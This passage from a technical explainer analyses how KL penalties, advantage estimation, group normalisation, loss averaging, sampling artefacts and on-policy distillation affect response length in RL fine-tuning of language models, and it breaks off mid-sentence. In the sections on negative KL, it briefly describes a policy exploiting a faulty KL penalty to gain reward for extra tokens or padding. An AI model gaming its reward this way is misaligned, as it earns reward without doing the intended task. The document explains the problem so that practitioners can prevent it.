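Neither Shah and colleagues nor Tang and Munos report response lengths, so their experiments don't test the predicted effect of the KL term's placement on length. Several studies of reasoning models report lengths, but they mostly compare training with a KL term to training without one.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) comes closest to a comparison of placements. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of a KL loss and a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. The run without any KL term had the best average benchmark scores and the best growth in response length, and both kinds of term slowed training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, cites this as evidence that KL regularisation can significantly restrict length growth. The result doesn't establish that a KL term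 restricts length growth more in the reward than in the loss.

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) tested the loss placement on its own, in a translation model trained with GRPO. With the KL coefficient $\beta$ set to zero, responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and trended upwards. Much of the gain in translation quality came before step 400, before length grew substantially. The KL term had been restraining length, even though a KL term in the loss doesn't penalize a token for the KL of the tokens that follow it. It most likely did so by keeping the policy's stopping probabilities near the reference's, though GRPO also divides by answer length, which has its own effects.

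Even a small coefficient can pull the policy strongly towards the reference. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second stage of training with K3 in the loss and a $\beta$ of only 0.001. The KL from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, undoing drift from the first stage. A policy that returns to its reference also returns to the reference's lengths. *DeepSeek-R1* periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy, so the policy was not held to its starting point. This allows length to grow in stages whether the KL term is in the loss or in the reward.

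A KL term can also slow a fall in length, which a pure length penalty would not do. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026) trained models on rewards computed from their own confidence or entropy, which often led to very short responses. With a confidence reward, a KL coefficient of 0.005 moderately slowed the shortening. With an entropy-based reward, one run collapsed to maximum-length responses without the KL term and to short ones with it. These runs only compare training with and without a KL term, but a pull towards a reference model that writes longer answers explains the slower shortening much better than a penalty on every token does.

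## How do advantage estimation and length averaging change the incentive?

When the KL penalty is in the reward, each token's return includes the penalties on all later tokens. But most algorithms don't weight tokens by that return directly. PPO uses an estimate that can leave out most of the later penalties, and GRPO rescales rewards within a group of answers. Many implementations also divide each answer's loss by its length. These steps can strengthen or weaken the incentive to write short answers, and some affect length even without a KL term.

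### Generalised advantage estimation

A return-to-go depends on every later token, so it is noisy. PPO usually reduces the noise with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated robots. For each token, GAE first computes a prediction error from the value network's predicted return, $V(s_t)$:

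$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value after EOS is zero. It then adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return-to-go minus $V(s_t)$. With $\lambda = 0$, only the current error counts. Values in between reduce the noise but rely more on the value network. Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives 0.95 as a typical value in RLHF, at which an error's weight halves every 13 or 14 tokens.

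Suppose the value network outputs the same number for every prefix. The prediction errors before EOS are then the per-token rewards. Suppose also that the KL penalty is 0.005 per token (for instance, a $\beta$ of 0.05 times an average log-ratio of 0.1).

| $\lambda$ | Tokens remaining | Penalty in the advantage | Weight on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
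| 0.95 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.00004 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 0.10 | practically 0 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the penalty in the advantage is a tenth of its true total when 200 tokens remain, and it is no larger when 2,000 remain. This weakens the incentive to avoid a long continuation. But the final score shrinks far more than the penalty does, so an early token's advantage depends on the penalties for the next few dozen tokens and hardly at all on the quality of the answer.

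Schulman and colleagues also penalized their walking robots slightly at every step for effort and impact. To avoid the termination bias described earlier, they added a constant reward to every step, 0.2 for the two-legged robot.

### What an accurate value network restores

Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 biases the advantage only when the value network is inaccurate. If $V$ correctly predicts future scores and penalties, it falls by the full expected penalty as soon as the policy commits to a long continuation. That fall is part of the current prediction error, which has full weight at any $\lambda$, and later errors average zero. *TPPO* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models: with exact values, the one-step error equals the true advantage, while a change in value $\ell$ tokens ahead has a weight of only $\lambda^\ell$.

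The next table applies this to a decision to stop or to write 200 more tokens. Either answer scores 2.0, the policy chooses each option half the time, and continuing adds 1.0 in KL penalties. $\lambda$ is 0.95, and the example ignores the penalty on stopping itself.

| Value network | Advantage of stopping | Advantage of continuing | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | +0.50 | −0.50 | Stopping, by 1.0 |
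| Always 0 | +2.00 | −0.10 | Stopping, by 2.1 |
| Always 1.5 | +0.50 | −0.10 | Stopping, by 0.6 |
| Always 3 | −1.00 | −0.10 | Continuing, by 0.9 |

An exact value network restores the full difference of 1.0. An inaccurate one can exaggerate or reverse it, because the advantage of EOS depends on the gap between the actual score and the predicted value, while the advantage of continuing contains hardly any of the score. Underestimates therefore favour stopping, and overestimates favour continuing.

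Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that the value network alone can make answers collapse in length. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with the KL coefficient set to zero and a program that checked only the final answer. They initialised the value network from a reward model, as is common practice. Output length fell sharply, and the model solved only 5.6% of AIME problems.

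A reward model tends to give incomplete text a low score, so the initial values were lowest early in the answer. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages and argue that the policy therefore favoured them. The table suggests a more direct explanation, which is that stopping at an early prefix looks better than expected when the value of that prefix is too low.

Training the value network on answers from the frozen starting policy before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. The full method, which also used $\lambda = 1$ for the value network's own training targets, reached 41.9%. A fall in length during PPO training therefore does not by itself show that a KL penalty caused it.

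Setting $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well would remove the dependence on accurate values, but it brings the noise back. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, this lowered AIME accuracy to 29.4%. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, instead uses a $\lambda$ that depends on the answer's length $T$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, unrelated to the entropy coefficient. The weights in the first token's advantage then add up to roughly $\alpha T$, so a constant per-token cost grows with the length of the answer again. Removing this change lowered *VAPO*'s AIME score from 60 to 45. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses the same formula with a larger $\alpha$. *Le Critique* (2026) tested a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.999888, chosen to keep about 40% of the final signal at 8,192 tokens, and it produced significantly higher rewards than $\lambda = 1$.

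These papers tested the settings for accuracy, reward and stability, but the formulas also show what share of a constant KL penalty each setting would keep. The table gives that share for the first token of an 8,192-token answer, assuming an uninformative value network.

| Setting | Share of the total penalty | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.2% | practically 0 |
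| *VAPO*, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 5% | practically 0 |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 37% | 8% |
| *Le Critique*, $\lambda = 0.999888$ | 65% | 40% |

### The sign of the final reward

GAE can also affect length through the final reward alone. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues derive this effect for answers with no reward before the last token, so the derivation contains no KL penalty. The final prediction error, $\delta_T$, is the final reward minus the value just before it. It appears in every token's advantage with weights 1, $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$ and so on, which add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 when $\lambda$ is 0.95. The version of PPO they analyse divides the loss by the answer's length, which gives

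$$L \approx -\frac{\delta_T}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

plus a term for the earlier prediction errors. If $\delta_T$ is −0.5, the loss is about 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. If $\delta_T$ is +0.5, the losses are −0.1 and −0.01. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the final reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. With $\lambda = 1$, the final error has full weight at all $T$ tokens, so $T$ cancels and this part of the loss no longer depends on length.

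The optimiser adjusts token probabilities and does not differentiate $T$, so a lower loss for long answers isn't by itself an incentive to write them. But the weights on individual tokens do create an incentive in the same direction. EOS gets the whole final error, while a token 200 places earlier gets almost none. A negative error therefore makes the policy less likely to stop at that point, and a positive error does the opposite.

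The effect also requires an inaccurate value network. If every answer to a problem earned −0.5 and the value network had learned this, the final error would be zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predicted value settles between zero and the true return, so the error has the same sign as the reward.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the negative case with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and four olympiad problems it had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every answer received a reward of −0.5. Training used PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, no discounting and a limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as the answers grew longer, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. The correlation is weaker evidence than that, because the loss is divided by the answer length $T$ and would fall as answers grew, whatever made them grow. But the constant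 reward rules out the explanation that longer answers were earning higher scores.

Training on eight problems from the MATH dataset reduced average answer length over four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with little change in average accuracy. The checkpoints were chosen partly for their short answers, so these figures may overstate the typical reduction.

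A KL penalty in the reward instead lowers the return from continuing on average, whether the final reward is positive or negative. The two effects reinforce each other when the final error is positive and oppose each other when it is negative. In the stopping example, suppose both answers score −0.5 and the value network always outputs 0. Stopping then has an advantage of −0.5 and continuing has an advantage of −0.1. The update favours continuing, even though continuing reduces the true return by 1.0. Answers can therefore grow longer on unsolved problems despite a substantial KL penalty.

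### Group normalisation with the KL in the reward

GRPO has no value network, so it avoids the errors that one can introduce. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found across more than 1,200 training runs that PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO often matched or overtook it with larger ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Lambert notes that keeping the KL in the loss, as GRPO normally does, avoids an interaction between the KL and advantage estimation. The interaction can be severe if a run instead subtracts the summed KL from each answer's reward before normalising. For example, if four answers to a prompt have the same score, any differences in their advantages come entirely from the KL.

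| KL sum (nats) | Reward minus the group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $+2\beta$ | +1.07 |
| 5 | $+\beta$ | +0.53 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | $-3\beta$ | −1.60 |

The standard deviation of the rewards is $1.87\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels, and a coefficient of 0.001 gives the same advantages as one of 0.1. The overall amount of drift cancels too, so KL sums of 0.004, 0.005, 0.006 and 0.009 would give the same last column. If the answers drift by about the same amount per token, their KL sums are proportional to their lengths, and a KL penalty that was meant to be negligible becomes a strong length penalty.

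(Implementations usually add a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Lambert's example code adds 0.0001, so in this example $\beta$ would start to matter again only at around that size.)

Groups with equal scores are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, and they normally produce no policy-gradient update because every advantage is zero. When the scores differ, their differences usually account for most of the standard deviation. If the third answer scored 0, the others scored 1 and $\beta$ were 0.05, the advantages would be 0.79, 0.68, −1.69 and 0.23. The gap between the first and last answers would be 0.56, compared with 2.67 when all the scores were equal.

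Dividing advantages by their standard deviation can cause problems with or without a KL penalty. Wei and colleagues warn that it can give uninformative groups too much weight, especially with continuous rewards, whose spread can vary between groups by orders of magnitude. Subtracting a KL sum from a right-or-wrong score produces such a reward. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found a similar problem when PPO normalised advantages over a whole batch. As the policy approached the best possible reward, its advantages should have shrunk, but normalisation kept scaling them up. Using the raw advantages kept updates small and reduced overfitting.

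When the library settings put the KL estimate in the reward, whether $\beta$ cancels depends on the order of operations in the advantage code. If the code subtracts the KL and then normalises, $\beta$ cancels in groups with equal scores. If it normalises the scores first and then subtracts the KL, $\beta$ keeps its effect. $\beta$ also keeps its effect if the code only subtracts an average. For example, at $\beta = 0.05$, the four equally scored answers would have advantages of 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.15.

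### Averaging the loss

Training combines the per-token losses into one number. Lambert describes three common methods. The first averages within each answer and then across answers. The second averages over all tokens in the batch. The third adds up each answer's token losses and divides by a fixed constant, such as the maximum length. The table shows the weight each method gives a token in a batch with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 300, using a constant of 1,000 for the third method.

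| Method | Each token in the short answer | Each token in the long answer | Long answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | 50% |
| Over all tokens | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 75% |
| By a fixed constant | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 75% |

Only the first method gives tokens in the same batch different weights. In GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage $A$, so averaging within the answer gives a policy gradient of

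$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t) = \frac{A}{T}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Length averaging divides the advantage in the ordinary policy gradient by the answer's length. A correct answer with an advantage of +1 therefore gives each token a weight of +0.01 at 100 tokens and +0.001 at 1,000. An incorrect answer with an advantage of −1 gives each token a weight of −0.01 or −0.001 at the same lengths. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones.

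Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this length bias in GRPO. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They compared the two methods on MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and no KL term. Answers grew under both methods as rewards improved. With GRPO, they kept growing even after rewards began improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. The comparison changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging within each answer.

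The equation above includes the extra terms that a longer answer adds to the sum, and it still leaves the advantage divided by $T$. Fatemi and colleagues object that these terms keep the total loss from shrinking as the division by length might suggest. They are right about the size of the loss, but their own analysis of two correct answers also finds that the shorter one generally gets stronger reinforcement at its first token.

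The bias occurs in PPO implementations as well as in GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations, including those from TRL, OpenRLHF, VeRL and *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, and found that all five divided the loss by response length. The growth in length in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s KL comparison may therefore partly reflect this bias.

Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives each token the same weight, regardless of the length of its answer. *VAPO* adopted this method because long, flawed answers otherwise received too little correction, and reverting to averages within each answer lowered its AIME score from 60 to 53. Longer answers contribute more terms to the correct policy gradient, so their larger contribution under this method is not in itself a bias, though Lambert warns that it can favour verbose answers. A smaller distortion remains because the divisor varies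 with the batch, so a token gets less weight when the other answers in its batch are long. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids both distortions.

The same weights apply to a KL or entropy term in the loss. Averaging within each answer gives a token in a 5,000-token answer a fiftieth of the KL correction or entropy bonus it would get in a 100-token answer. Lambert's GRPO code adds the KL term to each token's policy loss before averaging, so the balance between the two terms at a token doesn't depend on length. If an implementation averaged them differently, the KL term would become stronger or weaker relative to the policy loss as answers grew.

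For K2 and K3 in the loss, averaging within answers changes the speed of the correction but not its target, because both corrections are zero when the policy matches the reference. K1 behaves differently, because its gradient averages zero only if training adds up the tokens or divides by a constant. Dividing by the answer's length leaves a gradient of

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] = \beta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right].$$

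Minimising the loss therefore reduces the average of $1/T$, which favours longer answers. In GRPO, this is equivalent to subtracting $\beta$ from every advantage. Training then treats every answer as slightly worse than it was, so the length bias for incorrect answers pushes the model towards longer answers. An entropy bonus has the same effect if the code differentiates the sampled surprise instead of the full entropy.

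*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite result. It also trained a model with GRPO, on four problems the model never solved, so every answer scored zero and only the KL term in the loss remained. Outputs soon fell below 80 tokens, although the plot's caption gives this as the minimum response length, not the average. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter answers incur a smaller KL penalty. That would explain the result if the KL were in the reward, but here it was in the loss. In the loss, K2 and K3 produce no update while the policy still matches the reference, and K1 averaged within answers would favour longer ones. Something other than the expected KL gradient, such as noise in the updates, must have started the collapse.

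## When does the KL penalty pay the model for tokens?

Training subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward, so the KL penalty rewards the model for producing tokens when the average log-ratio is negative. This can't happen if tokens are sampled from the same probabilities that training uses in the log-ratio, because the average is then a true KL divergence, which is never negative. But generation software often alters the probabilities before sampling, and if training runs on separate software, it may compute slightly different probabilities.

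Let $q$ be the distribution that actually produces the next token. The average log-ratio at a prefix is

$$\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

With plain sampling, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the last term is zero. Otherwise the last term can exceed the first, which makes the average negative. This happens when the sampled tokens fit the reference model's probabilities better than the policy's own.

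It is easy to sample tokens from one distribution and compute their log probabilities under another. Lambert's example code for measuring the KL uses separate calls for these two steps, and its result estimates the KL only if both calls use the same distribution.

### Ordinary sampling noise

Single tokens often have negative log-ratios even when nothing is wrong. Suppose three tokens are possible at every step. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With plain sampling, the log-ratio is −0.22 for 40% of tokens, zero for 30% and +0.41 for 30%, and the average is +0.03. Over 100 tokens, the total averages 3.2 nats with a standard deviation of 2.6, so roughly one answer in ten has a negative total. The KL penalty adds a little reward to those answers by chance, but the expected reward from the penalty for another token is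 still negative.

Large negative totals are very unlikely to occur by chance. With plain sampling, the probability that an answer's log-ratios sum to $-c$ or less is at most $e^{-c}$. This is because the policy gives each such answer at most $e^{-c}$ times the probability the reference model gives it, and the reference model's probabilities cannot sum to more than one. The same bound applies to the sum over several independent answers. If 64 answers average −0.1 nats each, their sum is −6.4, and the probability of a sum that low or lower is at most 0.17%.

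*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces each sampled log-ratio with the exact KL at that prefix. The new estimate has the same average under plain sampling, and its variance is never higher. It also made RLHF more stable. Because the exact KL at a prefix is never negative, this estimator cannot pay for tokens even when the sampling is faulty. (K3 cannot go negative either.)

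### Truncated sampling

Generation software often limits sampling to likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At the extreme, the software always takes the most likely token. A low temperature sharpens the distribution without removing any tokens, but it can have a similar effect if training still computes probabilities at temperature 1.

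The table uses the same policy and reference model as before, with a $\beta$ of 0.05.

| How the software picks tokens | Average log-ratio | Reward from the penalty over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.032 | −0.16 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.002 | −0.01 |
| Temperature 0.25 | −0.058 | +0.29 |
| Always the top token | −0.223 | +1.12 |

The true KL between the two models is 0.032 in every row. In the last row, however, the penalty favours longer answers. Each token adds about 0.011 to the reward, so a 200-token answer gets a reward 1.12 higher than a 100-token one.

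The sign of the average log-ratio depends on which model's distribution is more peaked. If we swap the two models, always taking the top token gives an average log-ratio of +0.22, about seven times the true KL. Truncated sampling therefore makes the penalty too large when the policy has become more peaked than its reference model, and turns the penalty into a reward when the policy has become less peaked.

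Importance weights don't solve the problem, because the discarded tokens never appear in the sample to be weighted. In the last row, weighting by the policy's probability would shrink the average log-ratio to −0.09, which is still negative.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a method called Keep Sampling Mask, which records the tokens that top-p or top-k sampling allowed at each step and restricts the policy to those tokens during training. The paper reports that combining this method with top-p sampling preserved language consistency. *Taming the Tail* (2025) instead defines the policy itself to exclude tokens that are much less likely than the top one.

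The KL penalty also depends on whether the restriction applies to the reference model. If only the top token is allowed and training rescales only the policy's probabilities, that token has a log-ratio of $\log(1/0.5)$, or 0.69. This is a true KL, but it penalizes the policy for the truncation itself, by 3.5 points of reward over 100 tokens. If training rescales both models' probabilities, the log-ratio is zero.

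### A minimum length

A minimum-length setting stops the software from choosing EOS until the answer has a certain number of tokens. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.generation_utils*, from an old version of the Transformers library, does this by setting the score of EOS to minus infinity. The policy's own probabilities don't change, so the software may have to pick tokens that have very low probability under the policy.

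Suppose the reference model gives EOS a probability of 0.1 at every prefix, and the policy has raised it to 0.9 without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. The combined probability of the other tokens has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, so each forced token has a log-ratio of $\log(1/9)$, or −2.2. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL penalty adds 0.11 to the reward for each forced token, or 5.5 for a minimum length of 50 tokens. That is more than the 4.50 the reward model gave the summary logged in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

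Once the answer reaches the minimum length, the policy stops immediately 90% of the time. The minimum-length setting fixes the number of forced tokens, and the ordinary KL penalty applies after them, so the reward for forced tokens gives the policy no reason to write more than the minimum. A run with this fault could therefore have a negative logged KL and answers that nearly all end at the minimum length.

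Two versions of the guidance for TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, disagree about this case. According to Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, the KL can go negative because the policy makes EOS very unlikely and the other tokens very likely. A forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a version in which the policy makes EOS very likely and the other tokens very unlikely. The arithmetic supports the forum version. If the policy lowered the probability of EOS from 0.1 to 0.001, the total probability of the other tokens would rise from 0.9 to 0.999, and each forced token would have a log-ratio of +0.10, a small penalty.

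### How training responds to the payment

A payment changes the policy only through the update, so its effect depends on where the KL term is. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that the software allows at a prefix, and $\pi(S)$ their total probability under the policy. The software samples an allowed token with probability $\pi(a)/\pi(S)$. The gradient of the log probability, which averages zero with plain sampling, then averages

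$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a)\big] = \nabla\log\pi(S).$$

Besides adding noise, K1 in the loss therefore steadily lowers $\pi(S)$ by moving probability to tokens that the software will not choose. With a minimum length, the only such token is EOS, so its probability keeps rising at the forced positions. With top-k sampling, K1 in the loss flattens the distribution, and the *Training FAQ* describes how the top-k tokens become less likely than under the reference model but the software still selects them. K2 and K3 in the loss do the opposite, because they raise the probability of any token with a negative log-ratio.

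With K1 in the reward, a positive KL reward on a token makes that token more likely, which reduces its KL reward next time. But a token's return also includes the KL rewards on later tokens, so training can favour text that leads to more positive ones. With truncated sampling, this can make answers longer. With a minimum length, it can favour text that looks finished before the minimum, if the policy is then much more likely to stop than the reference model.

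The *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting a negative KL can be much easier than learning to produce text that the reward model scores highly. This is practical advice from the library's developers, without measurements of how often such exploitation happens or how it changes output length.

### Padding and inserted text

Software usually generates answers in batches and pads the end of shorter ones to match the longest. The policy does not choose the padding tokens. According to the FAQ version in the forum thread, the policy can learn to give padding a very low probability unless the code masks or removes it.

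If the code includes padding in the KL penalty, the length effect can reverse. Suppose the longest answer in a batch has 300 tokens, each padding token has a log-ratio of −1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. A 100-token answer earns 10 from its 200 padding tokens, while a 250-token answer earns only 2.5. The payments come after EOS, so they reward stopping early. (If the policy gave padding a higher probability than the reference model did, they would become penalties and favour longer answers.)

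The mask also has to keep the first EOS and remove only the padding after it. The *Training FAQ* recommends using the EOS token as padding, since most decoder models have no separate padding token. A mask that removes every copy of that token would therefore also remove the decision to stop. The sample outputs in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* show a separate padding token after the end-of-text marker, which avoids the ambiguity.

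Agents have the same problem with text from their tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises computing the loss only on tokens the policy produced, so that search results and other tool outputs contribute exactly zero. It recommends building the loss mask as each piece of text arrives, then checking in code that the mask has the right length and is not all zeros.

A KL penalty in the reward needs the same mask. Suppose a search returns 500 tokens, and their log-ratios average −0.05 because the reference model predicts them slightly better than the policy does. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty adds 1.25 to the policy's reward for text it did not write, and the policy can get more by making searches that return longer results.

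### The recommended settings and one failed run

The *Training FAQ* recommends these generation settings for PPO:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `do_sample=True` | Samples instead of always taking the top token |
| `top_k=0.0` and `top_p=1.0` | Turns off truncated sampling |
| `min_length=-1` | Allows EOS at any point |

Older pages of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* give the same values. The example in the FAQ also limits generation to 32 new tokens. Such a limit doesn't make the average log-ratio negative, because the tokens before the cutoff are still sampled from the policy's own distribution.

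In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user reported a much larger negative KL in their logs, −5,529.82. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, that would add about 276 points of reward. The software displayed a warning to check the generation settings. The user had tried changing the data type, naming the EOS token explicitly, and setting a minimum length, which can itself cause a negative KL. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure.

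Ordinary sampling noise cannot explain such a value. But in the same log, the average ratio between the policy's current and earlier probabilities was about $2.4\times10^{15}$, when it should be close to 1, and other values soon became undefined. The probabilities themselves were evidently invalid. The thread doesn't establish the cause, so this failed run isn't evidence that a policy learned to gain reward from the KL penalty.

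### Different software for sampling and training

Even with the recommended settings, the sampling and training probabilities may differ. Large training runs usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters, because they differ in numerical precision and in the order of their calculations. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because a tiny numerical difference can make the two programs select different parameters.

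Most of these differences are small. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in token probability per batch was small, but the largest differences could reach 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

How this affects the KL penalty depends on which program computes the policy's log probabilities. If the training program computes them for both the policy and the reference model, the average log-ratio can be negative, but never below $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, where $q$ is now the sampling program's distribution. If that divergence is 0.001 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.05, the KL term can add at most 0.25 on average to the reward for a 5,000-token answer. It adds that much only if $q$ matches the reference model exactly,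 and less if $q$ has drifted from it.

If training instead uses the log probabilities recorded by the sampling program, the average is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which cannot be negative. But the penalty then counts the difference between the programs as drift, so the policy would receive a small average penalty per token even at the start of training, when it is identical to the reference model.

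Importance weights are more useful here than with truncated sampling, because both programs normally give every token some probability. The exact weights would recover the true KL at each sampled prefix. But they can be extremely large where the programs disagree, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a version that limits them. Yu and colleagues use a tighter limit for tokens that the policy considers likely. On three mixture-of-experts models, their method had the best average accuracy of those they compared.

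Much of the research on this mismatch measures accuracy or stability rather than length. Yu and colleagues evaluate accuracy, and an early report by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) plots rewards and gradient sizes from four failed runs. Two papers from 2026 measured length and got different results.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics. Average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. In the smaller model, the mismatch grew sharply and accuracy collapsed around step 300. The KL coefficient was zero, so the KL penalty cannot have caused the longer answers.

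The order of events suggests that length may worsen the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error from this mismatch is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives error bounds that grow more slowly with length, one of them linearly. These are all upper limits, so the actual error may grow more slowly. Lowering the learning rate after the jump in length kept the mismatch small and prevented the collapse, so longer answers alone did not make the collapse inevitable.

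In *Sparse Attention for Efficient LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers kept getting shorter until training collapsed. To save time, the sampling model used sparse attention, which uses only part of the earlier text for each new token, while the training model used all of it. The sparse model's answers were nevertheless about as accurate as those from ordinary sampling.

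Zhou and colleagues attribute the shortening to noisy training signals late in long answers, where the mismatch was greatest. Training the sparse model to imitate the full one prevented the collapse. Their policy loss has no KL penalty against a frozen reference model, so these results don't test rewards from a KL penalty either.

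## What happens to length when the log-ratio is the only reward?

Training on log-ratios alone has led to empty answers in some experiments and to answers that never end in others. Much of the difference comes from how training weights each token. If the weight includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, training tends to shorten answers, as a KL penalty in the reward can. If it includes only the token's own log-ratio, nothing discourages a long continuation, so length depends heavily on the log-ratio of EOS.

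These experiments use *on-policy distillation*, which trains one language model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*. The student writes an answer, and the frozen teacher then supplies a probability for every token in it. The reward for a token is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teach}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t),$$

which is minus the log-ratio, with the teacher in the reference model's place. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, code that already has a KL penalty needs only a one-line change, which swaps the reference model for the teacher. In RLHF, a reward model that prefers long answers can hide the effect of the KL penalty. Distillation doesn't need a reward model, so it can show what the log-ratios do by themselves.

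### How far the comparison with RLHF holds

If the weights include all later rewards, training minimises the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole answers. The best possible student is therefore an exact copy of the teacher, with the same answer lengths. Consistent with this, LMSYS (2026) reports that distillation with no task reward passed a teacher's shorter reasoning on to a Qwen3.5 student, which kept its performance.

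An RLHF policy begins as a copy of its reference model, so every log-ratio is zero at first, but a distillation student differs from its teacher from the first update, and a much smaller student may never close the gap. Distillation also has no separate score for good answers to offset the penalties. Because the log-ratio is the only reward, the coefficient $\beta$ changes the size of the updates but not the optimum. Distillation is therefore likely to show larger length effects than a typical RLHF run.

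The teacher may also be a separately trained model that ends answers in its own way. This problem doesn't arise when the teacher is a frozen copy of the policy.

### Counting every later token

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, developed an early version of on-policy distillation for language models. They weighted each token by the return

$$R_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y_u \mid s_u)}{\pi(y_u \mid s_u)}.$$

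They found that this return favours short sentences and causes the student to output empty responses. Each extra token lowers the return on average, and there is no final score to offset the incentive to stop early.

An empty answer is also penalized, because a good teacher almost never stops at the first token. Suppose the teacher does so with probability one in a million, and a student that writes a proper answer cannot get below 0.1 nats of KL per token. The calculation from the earlier two-length example then gives the probability that this student's best available policy produces an empty answer.

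| Length of a proper answer | KL of a proper answer (nats) | Probability of an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 5 | 0.01% |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 2% |
| 150 tokens | 15 | 77% |
| 200 tokens | 20 | 99.8% |

The student switches to empty answers once the KL of proper answers exceeds about 13.8 nats, which is the KL of always stopping immediately. A student that could match its teacher exactly would not switch, because its KL would be zero.

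Gu and colleagues changed the method in three ways. First, they split the gradient into a single-step part and a long-range part:

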